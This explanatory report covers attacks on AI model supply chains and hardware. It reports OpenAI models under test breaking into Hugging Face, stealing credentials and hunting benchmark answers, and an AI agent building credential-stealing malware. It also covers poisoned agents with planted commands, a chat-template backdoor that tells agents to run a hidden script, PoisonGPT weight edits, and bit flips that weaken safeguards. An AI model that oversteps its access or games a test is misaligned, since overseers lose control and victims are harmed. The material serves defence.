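Warnings to businesses have also become more frequent. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report from November (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), explains how poisoned datasets and models could hijack coding agents. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) warns companies that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. That is fair for attacks that make a model produce gibberish, but 250 documents had no effect when Hu and colleagues tried to plant a command.

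The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Hu and colleagues built poisoned agents that did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability and never ran the planted command on a standard set of 300 ordinary tasks. A company that bought such an agent and ran the usual tests would have had no reason to suspect anything.

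## Tampered model files on public repositories

Publishing a model that has already been tampered with is simpler than poisoning training data, which works only if someone else trains on the data. The attacker needs no access to the victim's system, because the victim downloads the file and runs it. Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and publish a repository, which is a folder containing a model's files and their history.

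An attacker can tamper with the code that runs when someone loads the model, the template that wraps each prompt, or the weights. Malicious code attacks the computer directly, while an altered template or altered weights can do harm only through the model's output. A defence against one kind of tampering often does nothing against the others.

### Code that runs on loading

Many model files use pickle, Python's standard way of saving an object to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and as heise online's *Hugging Face* explains, those instructions can include running Python code. Loading a malicious file can therefore give an attacker control of the computer before anyone uses the model.

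Hugging Face scans for such files but misses some. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle models that the site's scanners had missed. Two scanners reported no problem, and a third apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. The files were damaged, but Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before it reached the damage. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours, and the developers of one scanner updated it to handle broken files, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*.

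*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) describes a supposed language model that consisted of one 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. The file contained code that connected the victim's computer to the attacker's server, and no weights. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and no scanner had flagged it. Its size alone was suspicious, since even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

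Some models also include their own Python code, which the loading software runs only if the user allows it. On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog reported a fake Llama model that used such code to steal credentials. An AI agent had built it, and 14 seconds after the upload the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in a Hugging Face library that let a malicious repository run code without the user's permission on any machine that loaded it.

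An attacker can also ask the user to run a program. In May 2026 a Hugging Face repository posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copied its description almost word for word, and included a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) lists it among the site's top trending repositories at the time. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but also a suspicion that someone inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy. Download counts are thus poor evidence of a model's safety or of how many people an attack has reached.

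### The template that wraps each prompt

A small program called the chat template turns a conversation into the single sequence of text that the model receives, marking which words come from the user, which come from earlier answers and which are standing instructions. Because the template is a program, it can also add text, either every time or only when the user types a particular phrase. The added text goes to the model but doesn't appear in the chat window.

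*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker needs only ordinary file-editing tools to tamper with a chat template, and no access to the model's training. Pillar Security, a company that studies AI attacks, demonstrated the method in July 2025, a month after warning Hugging Face and LM Studio, a popular program for running models at home. According to TechIntelPro, neither classed the method as a direct vulnerability, which left users to check templates themselves.

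*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on November 27, 2026, was the first report of the method in real attacks on Hugging Face. Düzgün, who works on the security research project Malspark, found five malicious models from two accounts. All five were in GGUF, a format that packs a model's weights, settings and template into one file for use on personal computers. The per-model counts come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

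| Account | Model | Downloads by November 27 | What the attacker added | What had to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | Qwen3.5-9B, "abliterated" | 1,488 | A Windows trojan and, later, a malicious template | The user runs a command that the model prints |
| Mir2k | Inkling 2 Mini, "uncensored" | 458 | The same trojan, compressed, and the same kind of template | The same |
| timdedid | Three identical copies of Qwen3 1.7B, "uncensored" | 482 in total | A malicious template | An AI agent obeys an instruction to run a script |

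Mir2k put the trojan after the end of the weights. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file that its header points to, so they ignored the extra data and the model worked normally. The template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a particular command. If the user copied and ran that command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the trojan.

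The trojan could steal passwords from browsers, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam. It also targeted two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

Mir2k made the attack harder to catch by uploading the models with clean templates on November 22 and 24, then replacing the templates with malicious ones on November 26. Someone who carefully read the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong. People who downloaded the models before the swap have the trojan on their disks but not the instruction that leads a user to start it.

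The timdedid models targeted AI agents. Whenever the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not obtain the script, so what it did is unknown.

The result looks much like a prompt injection, but the attacker's text appears where the operator's instructions normally go, so training a model to treat emails and web pages as untrusted is unlikely to help much. Limiting what the agent may run would help, just as it does against instructions injected through an email.

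### How the scan worked and how far to trust it

On November 26, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them held GGUF files, containing 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. The five malicious models could be found without running any models. The scan read 572,184 chat templates as text. To check for hidden data, a scanner can use the header of a GGUF file, which lists the position and size of every block of weights, to calculate where the file should end and see whether it continues past that point. Malspark has published its tool, and 自由時報's *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026) notes that it can do a first check without downloading the whole model.

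The scan found five bad repositories among 226,310, or about one in 45,000. It looked for suspicious templates and extra data, and neither check would reveal altered weights, so it doesn't support Faisal's claim that only five repositories on the site were malicious. Another company, Protect AI, has scanned more than four million models for Hugging Face and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). Many of those are presumably harmless files that use a risky feature, so that figure isn't a count of attacks either.

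All five repositories were still online when the report came out on November 27. The next day, Faisal wrote that Hugging Face had disabled them for breaching its content policy. *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) also reports the block. By then the download count had reached 2,807.

The best independent check is Cornelißen's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). He queried Hugging Face's systems on November 29 and confirmed that all five were disabled. He also found a copy of a timdedid model still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads. Its digital fingerprint exactly matched that of the malicious file in Malspark's analysis. Taking down a repository also doesn't remove copies already on people's computers.

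Cornelißen confirmed that the same file was on a second site, but the account of what the trojan does still depends on Malspark's analysis, which most other coverage repeats. Malspark's headline figure of "2400+ Victims" is overstated because it counts every download as a victim, and Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as Malspark's report explains. Some of Mir2k's downloads predate the malicious template, and later ones did no harm unless somebody ran the command. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

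All five models were labeled as having their safeguards removed. This is a good lure because the original developers rarely publish such versions, so people who want one have to trust a stranger. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels on the site in July.

### Altered weights and PoisonGPT

A person can read a malicious template, but can't tell what altered weights do by looking at the numbers. The French company Mithril Security demonstrated this in July 2023 with a model it called PoisonGPT. The company edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", leaving out the "h".

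Mithril used an editing method called ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues had published in 2022. The method changes one table of weights, *W*, in one layer of the model. That layer normally turns an internal vector *x* into *Wx*. The edit adds a correction built from two vectors, *u* and *k*:

*W′x = Wx + u(k·x)*

The editor chooses *k* so that *k·x* is close to 1 when the text is about the first person on the Moon and close to 0 for most other text. The vector *u* pushes the model towards the new answer. The layer's output therefore shifts by about *u* on the chosen subject, but by only a thousandth of *u* on a prompt where *k·x* is 0.001. In GPT-J the table has about 67 million entries, roughly 1% of the model's weights.

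Mithril compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. This is a weak test, since there is no reason a false answer about the Moon landing should affect how a model handles hateful language. But nearly any benchmark would have the same weakness. A user who doesn't know which answer the attacker changed has little chance of asking the right question, and the attacker can choose a more obscure fact than the Moon landing.

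PoisonGPT was a demonstration that planted an obvious factual error, and Mithril, the company behind it, was developing a product to certify where models come from. Even so, none of the checks that caught the November models would have found the edit to the weights, because the file contained no extra data and needed no malicious template.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Mir2k, timdedid and Mithril all used accounts that anyone could have opened. Someone who broke into Hugging Face itself might be able to replace a well-known developer's files under the developer's real name, which would be far more dangerous.

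In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. They were active from July 9 to July 13, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, which draws on the company's technical timeline. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The models had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that they stole several kinds of credentials, including cloud credentials.

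Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users host on the site. It said this three days after the last recorded activity, while it was still working out whether any customer data had been affected. Investigators had a lot of evidence to examine, since they recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions. The finding is also more plausible because Hatagale describes the intruders as looking for the answers to a security benchmark, and changing other people's models would not have helped with that.

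The incident is therefore not a case of model tampering, but an intruder whose stolen credentials include permission to write to a repository could replace both a model and its listed fingerprint. For this reason, users might not want to rely on the platform alone to verify a file.

### What safer formats and scanners can stop

The most successful defence so far is to use files that can't contain code. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed to replace pickle, stores only the weights and a description of their layout. Its loader also rejects a file if the weights don't fill it exactly, so Mir2k could not have added a trojan in the same way.

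GGUF allows extra data at the end, but it too avoids pickle's main flaw. Düzgün explains that the common programs for running GGUF models process the template in a restricted engine that can't reach the operating system, so both attackers had to get a person or an agent to run a command. The formats made the attacks less reliable, and a user who never ran unfamiliar commands was safe from Mir2k's trojan.

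But a safe format protects only the file that uses it. Models in Safetensors also have chat templates, which are stored in a separate file, and a repository may contain Python code as well. No file format limits what a model's weights can make it say, so PoisonGPT would have worked equally well in Safetensors.

Scanners have offered less protection than file formats. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live November files, according to ThreatRoundup. Compressing the trojan had removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for. Cornelißen adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under two gigabytes, which leaves out many language models. A model with 9 billion weights, like Mir2k's more popular one, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight.

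Malspark's scanner did better because it looked for specific oddities in one format. But attackers can read its code too, and may write templates that look more ordinary. Users can avoid this problem by ignoring the template in the file and supplying one they have reviewed, which ThreatRoundup recommends to companies.

### What a signature proves

A checksum, or hash, is a short fingerprint calculated from every byte of a file, so changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. Cornelißen advises teams to record the hash of a version they have checked and to give everyone exactly that file. If a team had downloaded one of Mir2k's models before the template changed, this would have kept it from unknowingly receiving the new template, but the trojan would still have been on its disks. Cornelißen points out that an unchanged hash doesn't mean a file is harmless.

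A digital signature also lets users check who published a file. The publisher calculates the file's hash and combines it with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. If the publisher keeps the private key away from the hosting site, an intruder who takes over the site can replace the model but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement. If EleutherAI had signed its model, users could also have recognized PoisonGPT as an imitation, provided they knew to look for a signature and had the right public key.

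Signing a model file or checking its signature doesn't involve running the model. The calculation treats the file as a string of bytes, so it works the same way whether the model is sound, biased or backdoored. Mir2k could have put valid signatures on its files. A reputable developer could also train a model on poisoned documents without knowing it, then sign the model in good faith. Finding out how a model behaves requires testing its behaviour, and those tests have limits too.

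Signing also protects only those who use it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) found that nearly all packages were signed on Maven Central, a Java library site that requires signatures, but few were on Hugging Face, where signing was optional. A site's policy affected signing more than publicity about attacks did. The study predates a signing tool made specifically for models, which the Open Source Security Foundation released in April 2025. Nvidia has since begun signing the models in its catalogue. The share of signed models may have risen, but the 2024 result suggests that it will stay low wherever signing is voluntary.

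Many people who run models at home would benefit little even if every developer signed its model files. They use compressed GGUF copies, often made by volunteers, and compression changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer applies. A volunteer can sign the new file, but users then have to trust the volunteer. Testing the original can also miss tampering, because researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after someone converts them to GGUF.

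## Flipping bits of a model in GPU memory

A signature on a model file doesn't protect the copy of the weights loaded into GPU memory when the model runs. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that a program sharing a GPU with another user's model could make the model useless by flipping one bit of its weights, even without permission to read or write that user's memory.

### How Rowhammer works

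GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and reading a cell activates its whole row. Activating one row many thousands of times in quick succession can make charge leak in nearby rows, flipping a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Researchers have known of this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. Memory chips recharge every row many times a second, so the attacker has to cause the leak between two recharges. On the GPU that Lin and colleagues attacked, that took at least 12,300 activations in about 22 milliseconds. The chips also detect frequently activated rows and recharge their neighbours early, but they can track only a limited number of rows at once.

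### Why a single bit can matter

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent *e*, and ten give a fraction *m*:

*value = ±2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + m/1024)*

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110 (14 in decimal) and the fraction bits are all zero. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 11110 (30), so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead changes the weight only to about 0.5005.

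Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 products of weights and inputs, each product at most 0.5, so the total can't exceed 500. If a flipped bit raises one weight to 32,768 and its input is 1, that product alone is over 65 times the largest total possible before. The other 999 inputs then hardly affect the result, and the distorted value is passed on to every later layer.

### The attack on the A6000

The researchers used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent. They hammered four of its memory banks and found eight bits they could flip. They tried four of these bits against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Each trial took about half an hour and consisted of 50 attempts, each with a different weight stored in the memory containing the flippable bit. The table gives the lowest accuracy they recorded.

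| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in a fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

These models choose among 1,000 labels, so random guessing would score 0.1%. With one of the two damaging flips, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

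The result depended on where the weak cells were. None of them lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack had little effect on models stored in that format. The researchers found no flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory.

### What the attacker and the victim had to share

The attacker needed an ordinary account that could run programs on the victim's GPU. The GPU's error correction had to be off, and the victim's weights had to be in the same memory bank as the attacker's data. The victim also had to use a common memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which let the attacker influence where the weights were stored.

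The attacker did not need to know the weights, architecture or training data, because the attempts hit weights at random. The attacker could change one bit of the model but could not read any of it.

Commercial clouds offer this kind of sharing. Google's container service, for example, can let programs from different users take turns on one GPU. But the GPUHammer paper gives no figure for how many customers share GPUs with strangers. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default, which meets one of the attack's conditions but not the others.

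Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature rules out the attack by dividing a card's memory so that customers never share a bank, and its confidential computing mode does so by giving one customer the whole card. Large models also leave little memory for another customer. A model with 65 billion 16-bit weights takes up 130 gigabytes, almost the combined memory of three A6000s. The most likely targets are therefore small models on shared workstation cards.

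### Wrecking a language model

GPUHammer's flips made models worse at everything. Researchers later studied how few bits an attacker needs to flip in a language model if the attacker can choose them. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one well-chosen bit can reduce a language model's accuracy to near zero.

Models vary a good deal in how easily a single bit flip damages them. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used five methods to pick 64 bits each in each of three open-weight language models, then flipped the bits one at a time in software. With one method, 62 of the 64 flips cut Mistral-7B's accuracy by at least half. The same method found no harmful flips in Gemma-2-2B, and only five of the 320 flips from all five methods cut that model's accuracy by at least a tenth.

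The flipped weights in these tests were 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent. A flip can change such a weight by at most roughly the size of the largest weight in its table, so it can't multiply 0.5 by 65,536. This format removes the simplest way to produce a huge value, but evidently some bits are still fragile.

Random flips do much less damage than chosen ones. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) simulated random errors in 3 of every 10,000 bits of a language model with 125 million weights, or roughly 200,000 flips. The model collapsed in only 26 of 500 trials, and in some of those a single flip was enough to reproduce the collapse. An attacker who can't choose the bits usually needs either a great many flips or, as with GPUHammer, a number format in which many weights have a dangerous bit.

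### Steering one

A wrecked model is easy to notice. An attacker who wants the model to keep working but behave differently has a harder job, and *TFL* (2026) points out that most bit-flip attacks on language models have given the attacker no control over specific outputs. The number of flips depends on what the attacker wants:

- In *BitHydra* (2025), one to four flips made models continue to their maximum length on more than 90% of prompts, which makes them expensive to run.
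- *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that used about 50 flips to make answers wrong but still fluent. An earlier attack needed as few as three flips, but often produced obvious nonsense.
- Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, weakened the safeguards of ten open-weight models with 5 to 25 flips each, and of five models on a real A6000.

Apart from the A6000 test, these results appear to rest on simulated flips. The attacker would also need to know far more than in GPUHammer, since choosing the bits normally requires the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If a developer fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights private, an attacker may still be able to find its fragile bits by studying the public version. Wang and colleagues flipped the bit positions they had found in Llama-2-7B in three image-reading models built on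 it. All 64 flips from the most damaging method cut those models' accuracy by at least half. Coalson and colleagues also found that some flips carried over between related models. A closed model that isn't based on a public one is better protected, as long as nobody steals its weights.

Simulations also make the attack look easier than it is, because real memory has few weak cells and the attacker can't choose where they are. *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of planting backdoors by flipping bits, cites a figure of 0.05% for the share of cells that are weak and notes that hammering also flips bits the attacker didn't intend to change. On the A6000, GPUHammer found the equivalent of 16 flips per gigabyte, so any particular bit had about a 1 in 500 million chance of sitting on a weak cell. The attacker can move the model around in memory and try again, but an attack that needs 50 exact bits would still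 have been close to impossible.

### Error-correcting memory

The standard defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory. For every 16 bytes of data, the A6000 can store one extra byte calculated from them. If one bit in the block flips, the card uses the extra byte to repair it. If two flip, the card can detect the error but not repair it. If three or more flip, it may treat the error as repairable and produce the wrong data.

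All eight of GPUHammer's flips were single errors in separate rows, so error-correcting code (ECC) would have stopped the attack. ECC takes up about 6% of the card's memory, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% on machine-learning programs. These drawbacks help explain why it is often off. In July 2025 Nvidia urged customers to turn it on, according to The Hacker News (2025).

That advice held for about a year. In August 2026 some of the same researchers announced a much stronger attack, and *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The attack hammers the target rows far more intensively, and it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards with ECC off. On the most vulnerable card, the RTX A5000, the chance that a particular bit is weak rises to about 1 in 20,000. Attacks that need specific bits are therefore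 more realistic than they were in 2025, although the attacker would also cause more unintended flips.

So many flips also undermine ECC. If *n* flips fall at random among *N* protected blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about:

*n² / 2N*

GPUHammer's eight flips were spread over some 34 million blocks, which gives about a one-in-a-million chance that any two fell in the same block. On the A5000, the new attack caused about 94,000 flips among 17 million blocks, for which the formula gives about 265 pairs. The attack produced 306 double flips and two triple flips. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, which is why a defence that looked almost perfect against GPUHammer failed against the new attack.

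With ECC on, the A6000 had about one unrepairable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The researchers also used such errors to take full control of the host computer from an ordinary account. Finding suitable errors took about four days, and the final step took under two minutes. They did this on a machine with no other tenants and did not alter a model. But someone who controls the computer can read or change any model on it without finding a fragile bit.

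They could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn on ECC.

### Nvidia's revised advice

According to a summary by the research-computing group OSG (2026), Nvidia now recommends that customers turn on ECC, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares their GPUs. It also recommends enabling the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the main memory a GPU can reach. OSG warns that ECC is not a complete defence and that a driver update alone won't fix the problem.

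The IOMMU helps, but not in every case. Of the 27 usable errors that Lin and colleagues found on the A6000 with ECC on, 26 could give control of the host only if the IOMMU was off. The other was a triple flip that the card failed to detect, and it worked with the IOMMU on. Monitoring can also miss attacks, because an undetected error doesn't trigger the card's repair system and the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The researchers' first recommendation is to avoid sharing a GPU between customers, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

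### Checking the model while it runs

A server can also calculate a checksum of the weights in memory at regular intervals and compare it with the original file's checksum. If the two differ, reloading the file will undo the damage. Each check reads every weight once, which is roughly what a typical language model does to produce a single token, so checking every minute should add little work. The model could still give bad answers before the next check.

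Asking the model a few questions with known answers takes even less effort and would expose most wrecked models. Wang and colleagues found that many damaging flips made a model give the same output to different questions. A steered model could pass this test, so the checksum is the better defence against steering.

In two further studies, the attackers did not need to change the weights. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues used bit flips to gain access to all of an A6000's memory, with ECC off. They then altered one instruction in a code library that many models use. The accuracy of the same five image models fell to about 0.1%, and their running time changed by less than 7%. A checksum of the weights would not have detected the change. The checksum would have to cover the program code too, and an attacker with that much control might disable it.

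*JITterFlip* (2026) reports real Rowhammer attacks on the server's ordinary memory, which holds code that directs the GPU's work. Flipping one bit there could turn a language model's answers into gibberish. Another kind of flip left the answers correct but made them 97 to 125 times slower. One model took 106 seconds to answer a request that had taken less than one second. Checking the answers for errors wouldn't reveal this, though any user would notice the delay.

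### Newer memory

The published GPU attacks have not yet worked on the hardware that runs the largest models. Data-centre GPUs mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the GPUThor attack caused no flips on the HBM cards the researchers tried, or on cards with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. Recent HBM and GDDR7 chips also have built-in error correction that works without customers having to turn it on.

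This may reflect a lack of research on these chips as much as their safety. Built-in correction can hide single flips from a tester without preventing them, and like ordinary ECC it can fail when several bits flip together. Older HBM2 chips are not immune to disturbance. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports a related effect in all four that the researchers tested, although they left the memory without a recharge for one to four seconds, and GPUs normally recharge theirs within 32 milliseconds.

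A more lasting fix is for the memory to count how often each row is activated and recharge neighbouring rows before they leak too much. This removes the need to estimate which rows an attacker is using, a weakness that both Toronto attacks exploited. Standards for ordinary computer memory already include this method, but a software update can't add it to cards like the A6000.

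## Stealing the weights of a closed model

Attackers using GPUHammer could damage a model but not read it. Someone who copies a closed model's weight files has the whole model and can alter it or run it without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), is the fullest public study of how to prevent the theft of weights. It concentrates on weights because they take a great deal of computing, data and research to produce but very little to use. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but RAND cites an estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens once someone has it. A thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

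### How RAND built its framework

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, 12 security specialists from government or the security industry, and 6 independent AI experts or specialists in insider threats. RAND used these interviews and published sources to list attack vectors, meaning ways to get closer to the weights. It kept a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts knew of cases that had never become public.

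The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each of five classes of attacker. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. The scores are rough, because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND combined their opinions by judgement instead of averaging them.

Each score also describes a single operation, and a valuable target will face many. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a company faces 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

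### Mostly ordinary hacking, theft and bribery

The final list has 38 vectors in nine groups.

| Group | Vectors | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in ordinary software |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Passwords and keys that attackers steal, guess or trick people into revealing |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Weaknesses in the login and encryption systems themselves |
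| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, less secure copies, weaker ways to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, compromised suppliers, prompts that cause code to run, extraction, distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, side channels, entry to networks that aren't connected to the internet |
| Physical access | 7 | Entry to buildings and machines, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover |
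| Supply chain | 3 | Outside equipment, code and vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, pressure on the organisation |

Thirty-three of the 38 require no knowledge of machine learning. For example, someone can bribe an administrator for a copy of the files without knowing how a model works. Even in the AI-specific group, an experienced hacker could find a flaw in machine-learning software as they would in any other software, without understanding the model.

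The experts were also least sure about that group. Extraction from a commercial language model has so far recovered only the last layer, and distillation copies a model's abilities but not its weights. A thief who wants the actual weights would do better with the other eight groups.

A developer needs defenses against every group of vectors, because it might fix every flaw in its software and still lose the weights to a dishonest employee, or to someone who finds a forgotten copy on a less secure server. Eight of the vectors are probably usable only by the two strongest of the five classes of attacker, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

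### The five classes of attacker and the five security levels

RAND defines a security level (SL) for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough upper limit of their resources | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
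| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by more than one person |
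| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 puts employees and criminal syndicates in the same class because stopping either takes a similar investment, even though the measures differ. A system also needs two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

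In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also thought that no developer could use products already on the market to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Because their opinions varied so widely, SL4 and SL5 are better treated as informed proposals than as tested standards.

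They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests restricting what people with access can do. A researcher who can query a model and fine-tune it through a narrow interface rarely needs to copy the weights.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Weight files are very large, which gives the defender an advantage. The time needed to send one over a network is:

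*time = size in bits / bits sent per second*

A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 93 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second, but only two hours and 13 minutes at one gigabit per second. A developer that limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to the slower rate therefore gives its security team months instead of hours to notice a theft. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

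RAND's experts argued heatedly about these bandwidth limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others said they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Either view can be right, depending on the system. At four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens of text each second, which is plenty for a research team because it can serve around 600 people whose answers arrive at 50 tokens per second. A service with 600,000 simultaneous users needs about a gigabit per second for text alone, and a cap that high would hardly slow a thief.

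A large service can cap how much data each server sends, but it also has to watch the total, since 100 servers sending one megabit per second each could together send a terabyte in about 22 hours. Developers also move weights deliberately, for example to a new data centre, and those transfers need a faster route with its own controls. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the cap, because an attacker who controls the server's software could switch off a software limit.

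Several kinds of theft are beyond the reach of any such limit:

- A person can carry a storage drive out of the building, and a cap on one network doesn't protect copies held elsewhere, such as those a developer installs on a customer's own machines.
- Smaller models leave faster. LLaMA 65B's 130 gigabytes would take 12 days at one megabit per second, and storing each weight in fewer bits would shorten that further.
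- A patient attacker may be able to wait. RAND reports that most sophisticated intruders remain undetected for years, far longer than 93 days, so the cap helps only if somebody is looking for unusual traffic.
- Distillation needs only the answers that the service is supposed to send.

### Confidential computing

Encryption can protect weights in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before using them. An intruder who controls the server can then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the weights encrypted in memory and decrypting them only inside a protected part of the processor that even the machine's administrators can't read.

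The developer also needs to know that the remote machine works this way. The chip produces an attestation, a signed statement of the hardware and software in use, and the developer sends the decryption key only if the statement matches an approved set-up.

RAND found overwhelming agreement that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024. It would be particularly helpful against a cloud company's staff or a remote hacker who had taken over the operating system.

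It is much weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD chips use to sign attestations, and showed that this also undermined the attestations of Nvidia's GPUs. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine appear protected. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope, so a developer that relies on the technology still needs guarded data centres and trustworthy people inside them.

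### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

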